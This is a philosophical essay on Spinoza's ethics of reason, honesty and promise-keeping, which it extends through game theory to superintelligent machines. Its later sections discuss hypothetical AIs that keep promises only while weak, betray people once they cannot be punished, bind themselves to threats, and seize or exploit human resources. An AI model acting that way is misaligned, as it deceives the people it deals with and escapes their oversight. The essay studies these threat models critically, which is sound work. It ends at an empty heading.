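Spinoza uses Proposition 37 to derive how a person led by reason treats her enemies. In Proposition 45 he argues that hatred towards human beings can never be good, because we try to destroy a person we hate, which is bad by Proposition 37. He says envy, derision, contempt, anger and revenge are bad for the same reason.

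Suppose Hendrik tells the whole street that Clara waters her wine. In Proposition 46 Spinoza claims that if she lives by reason she will try, as far as she can, to repay his hatred with love or kindness. She will try not to feel hatred herself, because it is bad, and she will also try to free Hendrik from it, because she wants for him what she wants for herself. Spinoza claims in Part 3 that hatred grows when it is returned and that love can extinguish it, so she might invite Hendrik in to taste the wine. In the note to Proposition 46 he adds that someone who fights hatred with love can withstand many opponents as easily as one, and that those she wins over yield gladly because they gain power by it.

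Kindness does not always have this effect. Hendrik may take it for weakness and spread a worse story. Spinoza says only that love *can* extinguish hatred, and in the Appendix to Part 4 he admits that most people are readier for revenge than for sympathy. He writes that it takes skill and watchfulness to live with them, and considerable strength of character to accept each person as he is without imitating his emotions. He still thinks it better to bear their wrongs patiently, since human society brings more advantages than drawbacks.

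Repaying hatred with love also doesn't mean letting people do as they like. In the note after Proposition 63, Spinoza says that a judge who condemns a criminal to death from love of the public welfare, and not from hatred or anger, is guided by reason alone. So Clara may take Hendrik to court for slander if she does not do it to hurt him. The example also shows that Spinoza's "love" permits even execution. The criminal might reasonably ask what difference the judge's state of mind makes to him. Spinoza could answer that an angry judge is more likely to condemn the wrong man or to punish more than the public good requires.

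His view of pity sounds harsher. In Proposition 50 he claims that pity is in itself bad and useless in a person who lives by reason. It is bad because it is a kind of pain, and useless because, through reason, such a person already wants the good that pity leads to, freeing someone from misery (Proposition 37). In the note he adds that people who are easily moved by tears often regret what they do, partly because tears can be false.

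If two beggars come to Clara's door and one of them weeps, pity will probably make her give more to him, although the other may be hungrier. If she followed reason, she would find out what each of them needs. In the same Appendix, Spinoza limits what she owes them. He writes that no private person has the means to help everyone who is poor, so caring for the poor is a duty of the State as a whole.

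Friedrich Nietzsche counted Spinoza among the thinkers who had recognised the "worthlessness of pity", as Steinberg notes in *Imitation, Representation, and Humanity in Spinoza’s Ethics*. This is misleading because Spinoza limits the claim to people who live by reason. He says in the same note that a man whom neither reason nor compassion moves to help others is rightly called inhuman. Since he thinks few people live by reason, most of us would do worse without pity. A critic may add that knowledge alone does not move anyone to help. Spinoza agrees that only an emotion can overcome an emotion, but he thinks some emotions arise from reason. One is *generositas*, which Elwes translates as "high-mindedness", the desire, arising from reason alone, to help other people and join them to oneself in friendship.

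Spinoza distinguishes this friendship from an exchange of favours. In the note to Proposition 71, he says the goodwill of people led by blind desire is generally "a bargaining or enticement", whereas free men are thoroughly grateful to one another. In a close reading of Proposition 37, Minguy contrasts this community of friends with political society, which tries to imitate friendship by shaping whom its citizens regard as similar to themselves.

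### Does likeness make people useful?

Jonathan Bennett, in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), objects to the step from likeness to usefulness. Hendrik's nature tends to preserve Hendrik. If Clara's nature is like his, it follows that hers tends to preserve Clara, but not that either of them preserves the other. Spinoza seems to treat two similar natures as if they were one. Michael Della Rocca makes a similar criticism.

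The mistake, if it is one, first appears in Proposition 30. A quality cannot destroy itself, but one thing may destroy another that has the same quality, as one ram may kill another whose horns are like its own. The mistake appears again in Proposition 35, where Spinoza moves from what is good for human nature to what is good for each human being. Sleep is good for human nature, and so for both Clara and Hendrik, but Clara's sleep does Hendrik no good if he has to keep watch in her place.

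Bennett also argues that Spinoza moves too easily between preserving a thing and preserving its nature. If Clara died, the nature she shares with Hendrik would survive in him, but Clara herself would not be preserved. Spinoza has an answer for the case of a single person. In Proposition 39 he says that a human body lasts as long as its parts keep a certain proportion of motion and rest, so preserving that proportion in Clara's body preserves her body. This does not help with the shared nature, because the proportion in Clara's body can fail while the one in Hendrik's continues.

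Defenders of Spinoza can deny that agreement in nature makes two people one. Two people who agree in nature share some essential properties, including reason, but each also has others of their own. Spinoza then needs to show only that when Clara exercises the shared property, she also benefits Hendrik. Her sleep or appetite need not benefit him, but defenders can say that her reasoning does, because reason aims at a good that people can enjoy together, and whoever pursues it tends to leave more of it for others, as Clara did when she explained the proof.

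This reply seems right, but it gives up a good deal, because likeness is no longer enough to make one person good for another. Proposition 36, on the common good, must now support most of what Spinoza based on Proposition 31. Both Proposition 36 and the second proof of Proposition 37 depend on the claim that reason seeks only to understand.

Another of Bennett's objections is easier to answer. He argues that if two people agree in being rational, then two others agree in being irrational, so by Proposition 31 they too should be good for each other. Spinoza's example of black and white already answers this, since things that share only a lack do not agree in nature. Two misers are alike in lacking the power to keep outside things from ruling them. A critic might insist that their love of money is a real force, not just a lack. Spinoza can accept this and reply that the force comes largely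 from the money and other external causes, so it does not belong to a nature the misers share.

### When there is not enough bread

Understanding is not scarce, but the people who seek it need food and free time. In a famine there may be one loaf, enough to keep only one of two people, Clara or Hendrik, alive until help comes. Both live by reason. Each knows that the dead understand nothing, and by Proposition 39 each should count what preserves the body as good. Their highest good is common to both, but they can't both have the food they need to pursue it.

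A defender might say that reason does not set them at odds even here. Spinoza holds that reason works through ideas of what things have in common, so it does not represent this particular loaf. Clara's desire for it, and the conflict, come from imagination. This defence keeps Proposition 35 true, but it means that reason gives Clara no guidance just when she has to choose. It is also hard to reconcile with Proposition 65, where Spinoza says that reason leads us to pursue the greater of two goods, which we could hardly do without considering particular things.

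He has a better reply in the note to Proposition 35, which says that people provide for their wants much more easily by helping each other. Suppose Clara and Hendrik can each produce one loaf a day alone, and three a day together. If they share equally, each gets one and a half loaves a day. If Clara takes all three today and Hendrik leaves, she gets three loaves today and one on each day after that. After four days she has received six loaves either way, and from the fifth day sharing puts her ahead. Working together also makes shortages less common.

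This covers much of ordinary life, but not the famine, in which whoever goes without the loaf won't live to a fifth day. Spinoza never says that reason would have Clara give up the loaf, and in the Appendix he writes that everyone may, by right of nature, do whatever he thinks will advance his own interest. Proposition 37 commits her to wanting Hendrik to have what she has, but it doesn't specify how much she should sacrifice when only one of them can have it.

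Knowledge can also cause rivalry when it is valuable only because others lack it. Clara learns in the morning that a ship has sunk, and can sell her share in the cargo to Hendrik before he hears. If she tells him, she loses money. Spinoza would say she loses nothing she knows for certain to be good, unless the money would have helped her to understand. That is a good answer if she wants only understanding. But if she also reasonably wants a comfortable old age for its own sake, she has a motive to keep him ignorant.

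### Whose good does Clara want?

Suppose that Proposition 37 is true and Clara wants Hendrik to live by reason. According to the first proof, she wants this because his reason is useful to her. A rider may want his horse to be healthy because it is useful to him, but we would not call that moral concern if he sold the horse to the slaughterhouse as soon as it went lame. In an 1881 postcard quoted by Steinberg, Nietzsche called Spinoza a precursor and listed the denial of "the unegoistic" among the doctrines they shared.

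Steinberg's view that people can desire many things for their own sake does not by itself answer Nietzsche, because a person could want many things and still always intend the benefit for himself. But Steinberg also denies that Spinoza thinks people always intend their own benefit. If he is right, Spinoza's psychology allows Clara to want Hendrik to understand the proof for Hendrik's sake. Her own advantage could explain how she came to have this desire without being her aim when she acts on it.

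Spinoza defines love as pleasure together with the idea of an external cause, which fits this reading. When Clara sees that Hendrik's company increases her power of thought, she feels pleasure and thinks of him as its cause, so she loves him. She can then be glad of his progress without calculating what it will bring her.

Clara could also seek her own good throughout without Hendrik being only a means to it. A cellist in a string quartet wants the violinist to play well because that is part of playing good music together, which is what she came for. In the same way, helping others to understand might be part of living by reason, and Spinoza says in the note to Proposition 18 that virtue is to be desired for its own sake. This interpretation fits what he writes about friendship between free men. It fits the first proof less well. There he argues that Clara will want others to be rational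 because rational people are *useful*, which is how one would argue if their rationality were a means.

The purity of Clara's motives matters less to her neighbours than whether her concern lasts. She is more reliable than Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a child a fair price because it is to his own advantage and might well profit from a customer's ignorance if nobody noticed. To the extent that Clara wants to understand, she stands to gain from Hendrik's insight and not from his confusion, whether or not anyone is watching.

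But Clara's concern for others extends only as far as her reasons for it. Suppose that Hendrik is old and ill and will never follow a proof again. The first proof of Proposition 37 gives her little reason to sit with him, since he cannot become useful by living according to reason, and the second gives her little more, since he can no longer share what she loves. In the note to Proposition 70, Spinoza says that ignorant people are still people and could give us human help, "the most excellent of all things", in an emergency, but Hendrik cannot give even that. Clara may stay out of pity, or because she loved him before, and both are common and decent motives. Neither proof shows that reason alone would keep her there.

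## A promise that it would pay to break

Suppose enemy soldiers have captured Clara and will shoot her in the morning. Their officer offers to let her spend the night at home with her family if she promises to come back. If she promises and then runs away, she will live. Spinoza's argument that a person led by reason wants others to live well starts from that person's own interest, but Clara's interest now seems to lie in deceiving the officer.

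Spinoza claims in Part 4, Proposition 72, that the free man, his model of a person led by reason, never deceives anyone and always acts in good faith. To the extent that Clara resembled him, she would therefore go back to be shot.

### The proof of Proposition 72

Spinoza supposes that a free man deceives someone. Since reason guides whatever he does as a free man, reason would have recommended the deceit. It would then recommend deceit to everyone, and people would do better to "agree only in words, and be contrary to one another in fact" (in the translation quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Spinoza finds this absurd, because he has argued that people are more useful to one another the more they agree in nature.

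In the note, Spinoza considers a case like Clara's, in which a man could escape immediate death by breaking faith, and asks whether self-preservation wouldn't give him reason to deceive. He replies that if reason led this man to deceive, it would lead all men to do so. They could then never agree in good faith to join forces or have laws in common, which he also calls absurd.

Spinoza asks only what would follow if reason gave everyone the same advice. He doesn't claim that honesty will save the man, or that the man would be worse off alive and dishonest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the proof with Kant's argument against lying, in which a man borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. Kant points out that if everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises. Kant needs no further argument, because he doesn't think morality has to serve the agent's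 interests. But Spinoza has made self-preservation the only foundation of virtue. In the Appendix to Part 4, he writes that we may remove whatever could injure us "in whatever way seems safest to us", and for Clara the safest way is to lie.

Even if universal deceit would be a disaster for Clara, her own deceit need not bring it about. The merchants of Amsterdam will go on honouring their contracts whether or not one prisoner returns. Spinoza could reply that reason is the same in everyone, so Clara can't treat its advice as hers alone. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in 1985, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hofstadter imagined "superrational" players who know that they all reason alike. Each can infer that the others will choose whatever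 he chooses, so they can all safely cooperate. But Clara knows that few of the people around her are led by reason, and what they do doesn't depend on how she reasons.

Reason could also give everyone the same narrow advice, which is to deceive only when nothing else can save them from immediate death. Loans and sales would go on much as before, since keeping those agreements rarely puts anyone's life at risk. But people could no longer rely on promises made for moments of danger. No officer would release a prisoner on her word, and a sentry couldn't count on the comrade who had sworn to relieve him under fire. That loss is serious and perhaps a good reason to keep such promises, but it doesn't make common laws impossible. Spinoza needs that impossibility to show that the free man *always* acts in good faith.

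### Promises and threats

Spinoza writes about promises differently in his political work. In chapter 16 of *A Theologico-Political Treatise* (1670), he holds that an agreement has force only while it is useful. He adds in an endnote that no one can honestly promise to give up his right over all things. Under a state, where common law settles what is good and evil, he counts some tricks as evil. In the state of nature, each person is his own judge and may cancel his own rules when he finds it convenient, so there "it is not conceivable that stratagem should be evil". Clara and the enemy officer share no common law, so by the endnote's standard she does nothing evil if she tricks him, yet the free man of the *Ethics* would not do it.

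In the second note to Part 4, Proposition 37, Spinoza explains why people need a state. If everyone lived by reason, each person could keep his natural right to act on his own judgement without injuring his neighbour. But people usually follow their passions, so they have to give up this right and assure one another that they will do no harm. Promises alone can't give that assurance, because only a stronger emotion restrains an emotion, and people refrain from injuring others out of fear of a greater injury to themselves. Society therefore takes over each person's right to avenge wrongs and to judge good and evil, and enforces its laws with threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spinoza even says in chapter 16 of the treatise that it is rational to obey irrational orders from the sovereign, because becoming an enemy of the state is a greater evil.

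The threats don't conflict with Proposition 72, because people need them only to the extent that reason doesn't lead them. In Proposition 63, Spinoza says that someone who does good out of fear is not led by reason. In Proposition 73, he says that a person led by reason is freer in a state than alone, and keeps its laws because he wants to live according to the general good. Hendrik may repay a loan because he fears the bailiff, while Clara repays hers because she values living under common laws. If the bailiff fell ill and couldn't enforce the debts, Clara would still have her reason to repay, but Hendrik would not.

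### Can Spinoza have it both ways?

The endnote is harder to reconcile with the free man's honesty. One could try by separating what a person has a right to do from what it is rational to do. Spinoza measures a person's right by her power, so Clara has a right to do whatever she can, even if it is irrational. The endnote would then be about what she has a right to do, while Proposition 72 would be about what she would do if she were guided by reason alone. But in the *Ethics*, being guided by reason includes seeking what is useful to oneself. If a promise loses its force once it stops being useful, it is hard to see why Clara would still keep it if she were guided by reason.

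Don Garrett's 1990 essay on the free man's honesty relies on the free man being an ideal. No human being is wholly free, and someone who can survive only by lying is in the power of outside causes, so her best choice need not be what a perfectly free man would do. On this reading Clara may lie, and Spinoza can keep both Proposition 72 and the foundation of virtue. The note is a problem for Garrett, because in it Spinoza asks what "a man" in danger of death should do, and seems to rule out deceit even for him. Garrett's solution also means that nobody can use Proposition 72 to predict what an actual person will do without first asking how free that person is.

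Steven Nadler defends honesty without exceptions. He argues that persevering in one's being means maintaining one's power of acting, and that a free person would rather die than weaken that power by deceit. This reading fits the note better, but Nadler has to explain how one lie to an officer Clara will never meet again could weaken her more than a firing squad would. Garrett's reading seems preferable because it doesn't require Clara to die for an ethics that was supposed to be founded on her own preservation.

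### Keeping faith because it pays

Spinoza does not show, on either reading, that honesty always serves the honest person's interests. A more modest argument is that it often does, because people usually deal with one another more than once.

Each month Clara sends Hendrik a sealed cask of wine, and he sends her a sealed bale of cloth. Either can cheat by sending water or rags. If both are honest, each gains 3 guilders. If Clara cheats while Hendrik is honest, she gains 5, because she has his cloth and can still sell her wine. He gains 0, because he has given up his cloth for a cask of water. If both cheat, each gains 1, since they keep their own goods but miss the benefit of the exchange.

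In a single exchange, Clara does better by cheating, whatever Hendrik does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if he isn't. The same is true for him, so if both calculate carefully, they will each get 1 when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two prisoners who can each shorten their own sentence by informing on the other.

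Now the exchange repeats every month with no fixed end. Hendrik will be honest until Clara cheats him, and from then on he will always cheat her. Clara values one guilder next month as much as *w* guilders now, and one guilder the month after as much as *w*² guilders now. The weight *w* is below 1 if she is at all impatient, or if the trade might end.

If she stays honest, she gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).

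If she cheats now, she gets 5 + *w* + *w*² + …, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator, 2, is the extra she gains this month by cheating. The denominator, 4, is the difference between what she earns by cheating a man who trusts her and what she earns by trading with one who no longer does. With a weight of 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 guilders to her and cheating 6.5. With a weight of 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

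This gives Clara a good reason to be honest with a neighbour she expects to deal with for years. It gives her no reason to go back to the officer, because if she returns there will be no next month. It also fails if both traders know which exchange will be last. Each will cheat in that one, so neither has a reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to the first.

### When one side is much stronger

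Suppose that Hendrik, who is just as intelligent and patient as before, now hires armed men. If trade breaks down, he can send them to Clara's cellar, and after paying them he gains 4 guilders a month from open conflict instead of 1. For honesty to pay, his weight on the next month would have to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2. But the weight is always below 1, since a weight of 1 would mean that he valued a guilder later as much as a guilder now and was certain that the trade would continue. Clara's retaliation doesn't punish him, because he gets 4 guilders a month from fighting her and only 3 from trading honestly.

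A smaller advantage makes honesty harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. If Hendrik got 2 from conflict, he would need a weight of about 0.67, and if he got 2.5, he would need 0.8. If he got 3, no weight below 1 would be enough.

A machine much stronger than people would be in Hendrik's position if it could get more from them by force than by honest dealing. Better reasoning about means wouldn't help them, since the machine would only see more clearly that it didn't need to keep its promises. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. An intelligent agent might find it useful to treat others well, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent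 machine unless its designers deliberately provide for them.

Lincoln Cannon heard Fox present the argument and describes it in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010). He reports that Fox held that useful kindness of the first sort depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that we may not have this capacity over a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human being. The cloth trade depends on all three. Honest trade must reward Hendrik with 3, a breakdown must leave him with less, and Clara must be able to recognise rags when she gets them. If he could pass them off as cloth, he would gain 5 every month and she would never retaliate.

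An article on the online forum LessWrong, which cites Fox and Shulman, concludes that benevolence is useful to a machine only while humans have roughly equal power. The figures above suggest a looser condition. Hendrik can be much stronger than Clara and still have reason to trade honestly, if he would lose enough by fighting her. But if his advantage keeps growing, it will eventually outweigh that loss.

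This matters for promises a machine makes while it is weak. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people letting a young machine grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to use a share of the universe's resources for human benefit. They expect it to break the promise once nobody can punish it, and they point to European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes when the tribes could no longer resist. They grant in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that weaker machines may keep their deals. Even a long record of kept promises from a weak machine would therefore be little evidence of what it would do when strong, because a treacherous machine would also have had reason to keep them.

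### Uncertainty, reputation and trade

A machine may not know whether it is strong enough to win. Suppose that after a betrayal it has a probability *p* of winning and getting 4 in every later round, and that otherwise it loses and gets 0 in each. Its average is then 4*p* a round, compared with 3 for keeping its promise, so a patient enough machine would still keep its promise whenever *p* was below 0.75. If *p* were 0.5, it would need a weight of about 0.67.

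In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggests that if people can't build reliably safe machines, they could build machines whose demands can be met with few resources, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it would get by fighting and winning. If people raised the reward for cooperating from 3 to 3.5, a very patient machine would prefer to fight only if it were more than 87.5% sure of winning. A machine that wanted nothing beyond 3 would have no reason to risk fighting.

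Spinoza begins the argument of Part 4 with the axiom that for any individual thing there is a stronger one that can destroy it. If this applies to machines, no machine could be sure of escaping punishment for ever. But whatever was stronger than the machine might not care about promises made to human beings. Uncertainty is also a poor basis for the claim that reason leads to goodness, because a more intelligent machine would probably judge its own strength more accurately, and it could wait until it was sure.

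Reputation may be a better reason to keep promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it explains much of human honesty. People who keep their word find partners, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than honesty limited to cases where reputation was at risk. As a result, people sometimes keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give a machine the same dislike of cheating. They expect it to keep promises only to those who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers.

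Other machines might be able to tell whether a machine will keep its promise. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, researchers designed a program called FairBot for a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code is different. Human beings can't read a machine's reasoning this way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so she should buy it only if she is at least 80% sure that it runs. A dishonest salesman is as ready as an honest one to promise her that it does.

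However, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine could benefit from changing its own goals so that others would believe its promises. This works only if others can observe at least part of those goals. The argument is a good answer to the LessWrong article's point that an agent which changes its goals is generally less likely to achieve the ones it has. A merchant who makes herself unable to cheat may earn more than one who still can. But Miller and colleagues say such a change could make a machine better at threats and blackmail. A machine that could bind itself to keep its word could also bind itself to carry out a threat, and it would choose whichever served its existing goals.

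Finally, a machine might gain more from living alongside people than from robbing them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, studies a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. In one of his models, people can't punish the machine because it is too strong, but they can move their production to a rival machine. They leave for good if it takes everything and stay if it takes only part. Write *S* for its gain from taking everything once, *T* for its gain each round from taking part, and *s* for what it gets each round after people have left. The machine does at least as well by taking only part if *w*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* = 5, *T* = 3 and *s* = 1, the weight must again be at least 0.5. The condition is the same if people have nowhere to go, because they produce less after losing everything. Thompson expects a machine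 to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan.

He assumes, however, that *s* is smaller than *T*. A machine that got 4 a round after people had fled or stopped working would fall outside his models, and its patience would not protect them. His best reason for expecting *s* to be low is that even a machine that mined zinc better than people might have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it would gain more by leaving the mining to them. That would no longer hold if the machine could build simple mining robots that cost less to run than a person costs to feed.

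The machine in these models doesn't deal honestly with people either. Honest trade is its least profitable option in both models, so it always takes part of what people produce and gives nothing in return, whereas Kant's shopkeeper charged a fair price. Thompson acknowledges that this could amount to slavery, in which the machine would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they raised output.

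In Thompson's last model the machine does trade, although it meets people only once. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, so the machine has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if the weight it puts on the later delivery is at least its gain from ignoring people divided by its gain from trade. If those gains are 2 and 3, the weight must be at least about 0.67. People don't have to trust the machine's word, because it pays first. But the model ends when they deliver the zinc, so the machine never has a chance to take its payment back. A machine that strong could do so if people went on living beside it.

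## A rational being that is not human

Spinoza's argument relies on Clara and Hendrik both being human. He holds that people led by reason want one another's good because they agree in nature, but he never asks what reason would lead a being of another kind to want. He comes closest to this question in his remarks on animals, which he thinks have feelings but a different nature from ours. Anyone who expects a rational machine to care about people for Spinoza's reasons therefore has to extend his argument.

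### What Spinoza permits us to do to animals

In the first note to Part 4, Proposition 37, Spinoza writes that the law against slaughtering animals rests on superstition and "womanish pity". He argues that reason teaches us to associate with other people, because that is useful to us, but not with animals, whose nature differs from ours, so we may use them as we please. In section 26 of the Appendix he extends this to everything except human beings. He knows of nothing else "in whose mind we may rejoice" or that we can befriend, so he thinks our own advantage doesn't require us to preserve other things, and we may keep them, destroy them or adapt them to our use.

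Spinoza holds this view even though he accepts that animals feel. In the note to Part 3, Proposition 57, he says we cannot doubt that they do once we know the origin of the mind. But he argues that emotions differ as much as the natures of those who have them. A horse and a man may both feel the urge to procreate, for example, but it is a different desire in each. So if Clara works her horse to exhaustion, its suffering does not in itself give her a reason to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spinoza thinks a person has such a reason only when her own welfare depends on the animal's, as a farmer's depends on his stock.

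He also writes that we have the same rights over animals as they have over us. But he measures right by power, so he concludes that people have far greater rights over animals than animals have over people. On his view, neither Clara nor a wolf does wrong by killing the other.

The encyclopedia cites John Grey for doubting that Spinoza should have held this view, given his first principles. One reason for doubt is Spinoza's claim that the more a thing agrees with our nature, the more useful it is to us, and vice versa (Part 4, Proposition 31, corollary). An ox that ploughs a farmer's field is more useful to him than a neighbour who burns down his barn, so the ox should agree with the farmer's nature more than the neighbour does. Spinoza could answer that the neighbour does harm only through his passions, and would be more useful than the ox if he lived by reason. But the ox would still agree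 with the farmer's nature to some degree, and Spinoza treats animals as if they didn't agree with our nature at all.

### The same argument from the machine's side

Suppose a machine runs the port of Amsterdam and reasons at least as well as Clara. It wants the ground under her house for a power station. Applying Spinoza's reasoning about animals to this machine gives the following argument.

1. Reason leads each being to seek what is useful to it.
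2. The things most useful to a being are those that agree with its nature.
3. Reason does not require a being to preserve things of a different nature, so it may use them as suits it best.
4. Human beings differ in nature from the machine.
5. So the machine may use Clara as suits it best.

Spinoza draws these conclusions about reason only for human beings, but they rest on the striving to persist, which he attributes to everything. The machine could grant that Clara will suffer when it pulls down her house, just as Spinoza grants that horses suffer. If right depends on power, a machine that could clear her street before anyone stopped it would have the right to do so. It might feed and house her if it needed her labour, as a farmer looks after his cattle.

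By the same reasoning, people may act against the machine, and each side should try to be the stronger. Clara and her neighbours may cut off its electricity for as long as they can, and it could not accuse them of any wrong.

Many readers will reject the third premise because they think that pain matters, whoever feels it. They can then object to what the machine does to Clara and to what Clara does to the horse. But this adds a principle of concern for others that Spinoza hoped to do without, and they would have to show separately that reason leads a machine to accept it. Anyone who wants to defend Spinoza's argument without that principle has to deny the fourth premise, that human beings differ in nature from the machine, and whether that premise is true depends on what "nature" means.

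### Nature as membership of a species

In section 9 of the Appendix to Part 4, Spinoza says that nothing can agree more with a thing's nature than other individuals of the same species. In the first corollary to Proposition 35, he says that what agrees most with a man's nature is "obviously, man". If he means this literally, his argument doesn't apply to the machine, however well it reasons. The machine might want the good of other machines of its own kind, but Proposition 37 would give it no reason to want Clara's.

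Proposition 70 suggests how much being human can matter. Spinoza says that a free man who lives among ignorant people tries to avoid their favours, because an ignorant giver sets his own value on a gift and feels hurt if the receiver seems to value it less. If Hendrik gives Clara a vase and then finds it in her cellar, he may come to hate her. But the ignorant are still human and might help us in an emergency, so Spinoza adds in the note that we must often accept their favours and repay them in kind. When we refuse, he says, we should take care not to seem to despise them.

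Hendrik deserves this courtesy even though he isn't led by reason. A machine wouldn't share his humanity, so only the other part of Spinoza's explanation would apply to it, that it might need his help. If its cooling failed and only Hendrik could mend the pump, it would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with him, but it would lose that reason once it had a robot that mended pumps.

A difference in nature would remove envy as a cause of conflict. In the corollary to Part 3, Proposition 55, Spinoza claims that people envy virtues only in their equals. We don't envy trees for being tall or lions for being brave, because we don't expect such powers of ourselves. If the machine is no more our equal than a lion is, it won't envy Clara. But it would still want her land for a power station.

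Spinoza's own theory of knowledge is a problem for this interpretation. In the first note to Part 2, Proposition 40, he explains that general notions such as "man" and "horse" arise when the body receives more images than it can keep distinct. The mind loses the small differences and keeps whatever struck it most. People who have admired human stature think of man as an animal that stands upright, while others think of him as an animal that laughs, a featherless biped or a rational animal. Such a notion varies with each person's experience, so Spinoza can't safely base a proof on it.

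He also says, in the note to Part 2, Proposition 10, that what belongs to a thing's essence can neither exist nor be conceived without that thing. If Clara's essence cannot exist without Clara, Hendrik doesn't have it either, and no two individuals share an essence. A defender can reply that we may form a better notion of a human being from properties that human bodies have in common. But then people agree because they have these properties, and a machine might have some of them too.

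### Nature as reason

Spinoza's argument for harmony between people depends only on their reason, not on their flesh or birth. For Spinoza, the essence of reason is to understand. A machine that understood why there is no largest prime would understand the same thing Clara does. So if people agree in nature by understanding things, a machine led by reason agrees in nature with them too, and the argument that it may treat Clara like a horse fails.

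This reading fits the proofs better than the species reading does. It is also consistent with the Appendix's remark about friendship, because Spinoza writes there only that we *know* of nothing besides human beings that we could befriend. Someone who applies his argument to machines could say that Spinoza had never met a rational machine.

However, the machine would agree with people only in part, because passion leads most of them, and Spinoza held that passion is no basis for agreement. The machine would agree with Clara while she worked through a proof, but not while she lay awake, afraid of losing her house. If it valued only her reason, it might move her to a quiet room with good books and think it had done her no harm.

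A defender can answer that Proposition 37 deals with this problem, since a being led by reason will try to make others rational. Spinoza says in the Appendix that no one can show his skill better than by educating people until they live by their own reason. The machine might therefore become Hendrik's teacher. But the first proof of Proposition 37 depends on rational people being useful. Clara has to find rational companions among the people around her because she cannot copy herself. A machine might be able to, and if copying takes an afternoon while educating Hendrik takes twenty years, a machine looking for rational company would do better to make the copy.

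The defender could say that a copy is poor company because it has the original's knowledge and makes the same mistakes, whereas Hendrik may notice something new. This is a good reason to keep people around, but it weakens as the machine learns to build machines that differ from it. The machine might also want to understand human beings, and Spinoza remarks in the note to Proposition 35 that human actions deserve study more than those of animals. But wanting to study people would not by itself stop the machine from harming them, just as entomologists kill many of the beetles they study.

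In section 7 of the Appendix, Spinoza warns that a man who lives among individuals very unlike himself can hardly adapt to them without changing greatly. He is writing about a man's place in nature, but the warning also applies to people who live beside a more powerful machine. If reason were all that people and the machine had in common, and people had little of it, then people, being weaker, would have to do most of the changing.

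### Nature as shared properties

Spinoza also says that agreement comes in degrees. In Part 2, he bases reason on *common notions*, which are ideas of properties that things share. All bodies take up space and can move faster or slower, so anyone can understand these properties adequately (Proposition 38). The mind also has adequate ideas of properties that belong only to the human body and the bodies that regularly affect it (Proposition 39). Whatever follows from adequate ideas is adequate too (Proposition 40). In a corollary, Spinoza adds that the more a mind's body has in common with other bodies, the more things the mind can understand adequately.

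Together with the corollary to Part 4, Proposition 31, this suggests that a machine would agree with Clara, and be good for her, as far as they had properties in common. But Spinoza gives no scale for comparing these properties. Clara gets hungry, cold and frightened, as her dog does, and understands geometry, as the machine does. If bodily needs count most, she has more in common with the dog, and if understanding counts most, with the machine. On this reading agreement also becomes one consideration among others, so the machine could have some reason to preserve Clara because of what they share, and a stronger reason to take her land.

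*Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics*, a proposal posted to LessWrong, makes much more of what people and machines have in common. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system's aims agree with those of the people it serves. The writer suggests training a language model on a structured version of the *Ethics* and giving it authority over the rest of a larger system, so that it works like a conscience. The writer argues that people and machines are both expressions of Spinoza's one substance, and that a machine that fully understood this would see that harming people contradicts its own essence and would need no rules against it. On this view, greater capability would bring deeper understanding, and so better conduct.

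In Spinoza's system, the fact that everything is one substance doesn't imply that the machine would be harmless. Clara, the wolf and the plague are all expressions of that substance, and they kill one another. In Part 2, Proposition 37, Spinoza says that what is common to all things does not constitute the essence of any particular thing. In the note to Proposition 10, he says that nothing can exist or be conceived without God, but that God does not belong to the essence of individual things. The machine could therefore harm Clara without contradicting anything in its own essence. Spinoza is also a counterexample to the psychological part of the argument, since he understood as well as anyone that animals belong to the same Nature as he did, and still thought he could use them as he pleased.

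The writer's better argument is Spinoza's point that understanding isn't scarce. But a machine whose only goal is understanding still needs electricity and space for its processors, which are scarce. Greater capability also doesn't ensure that a machine will have this goal. Spinoza's tradesman can correctly find the fourth number in a proportion using a rule he has never understood, so being able to get the right answer doesn't require understanding.

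No experiment supports the proposal yet. LessWrong rejected the post automatically under its rule against work that relies on language models, but that is little evidence about whether the argument is sound. The writer concedes that training might produce only skilful imitation, and suggests checking whether the model offers Spinozist reasons for its decisions without being asked. A model trained on the *Ethics* could do that and still behave badly. A more informative test would examine what the model does when acting on those reasons means giving up something it is trying to get.

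### Does a machine strive, and does it have a mind?

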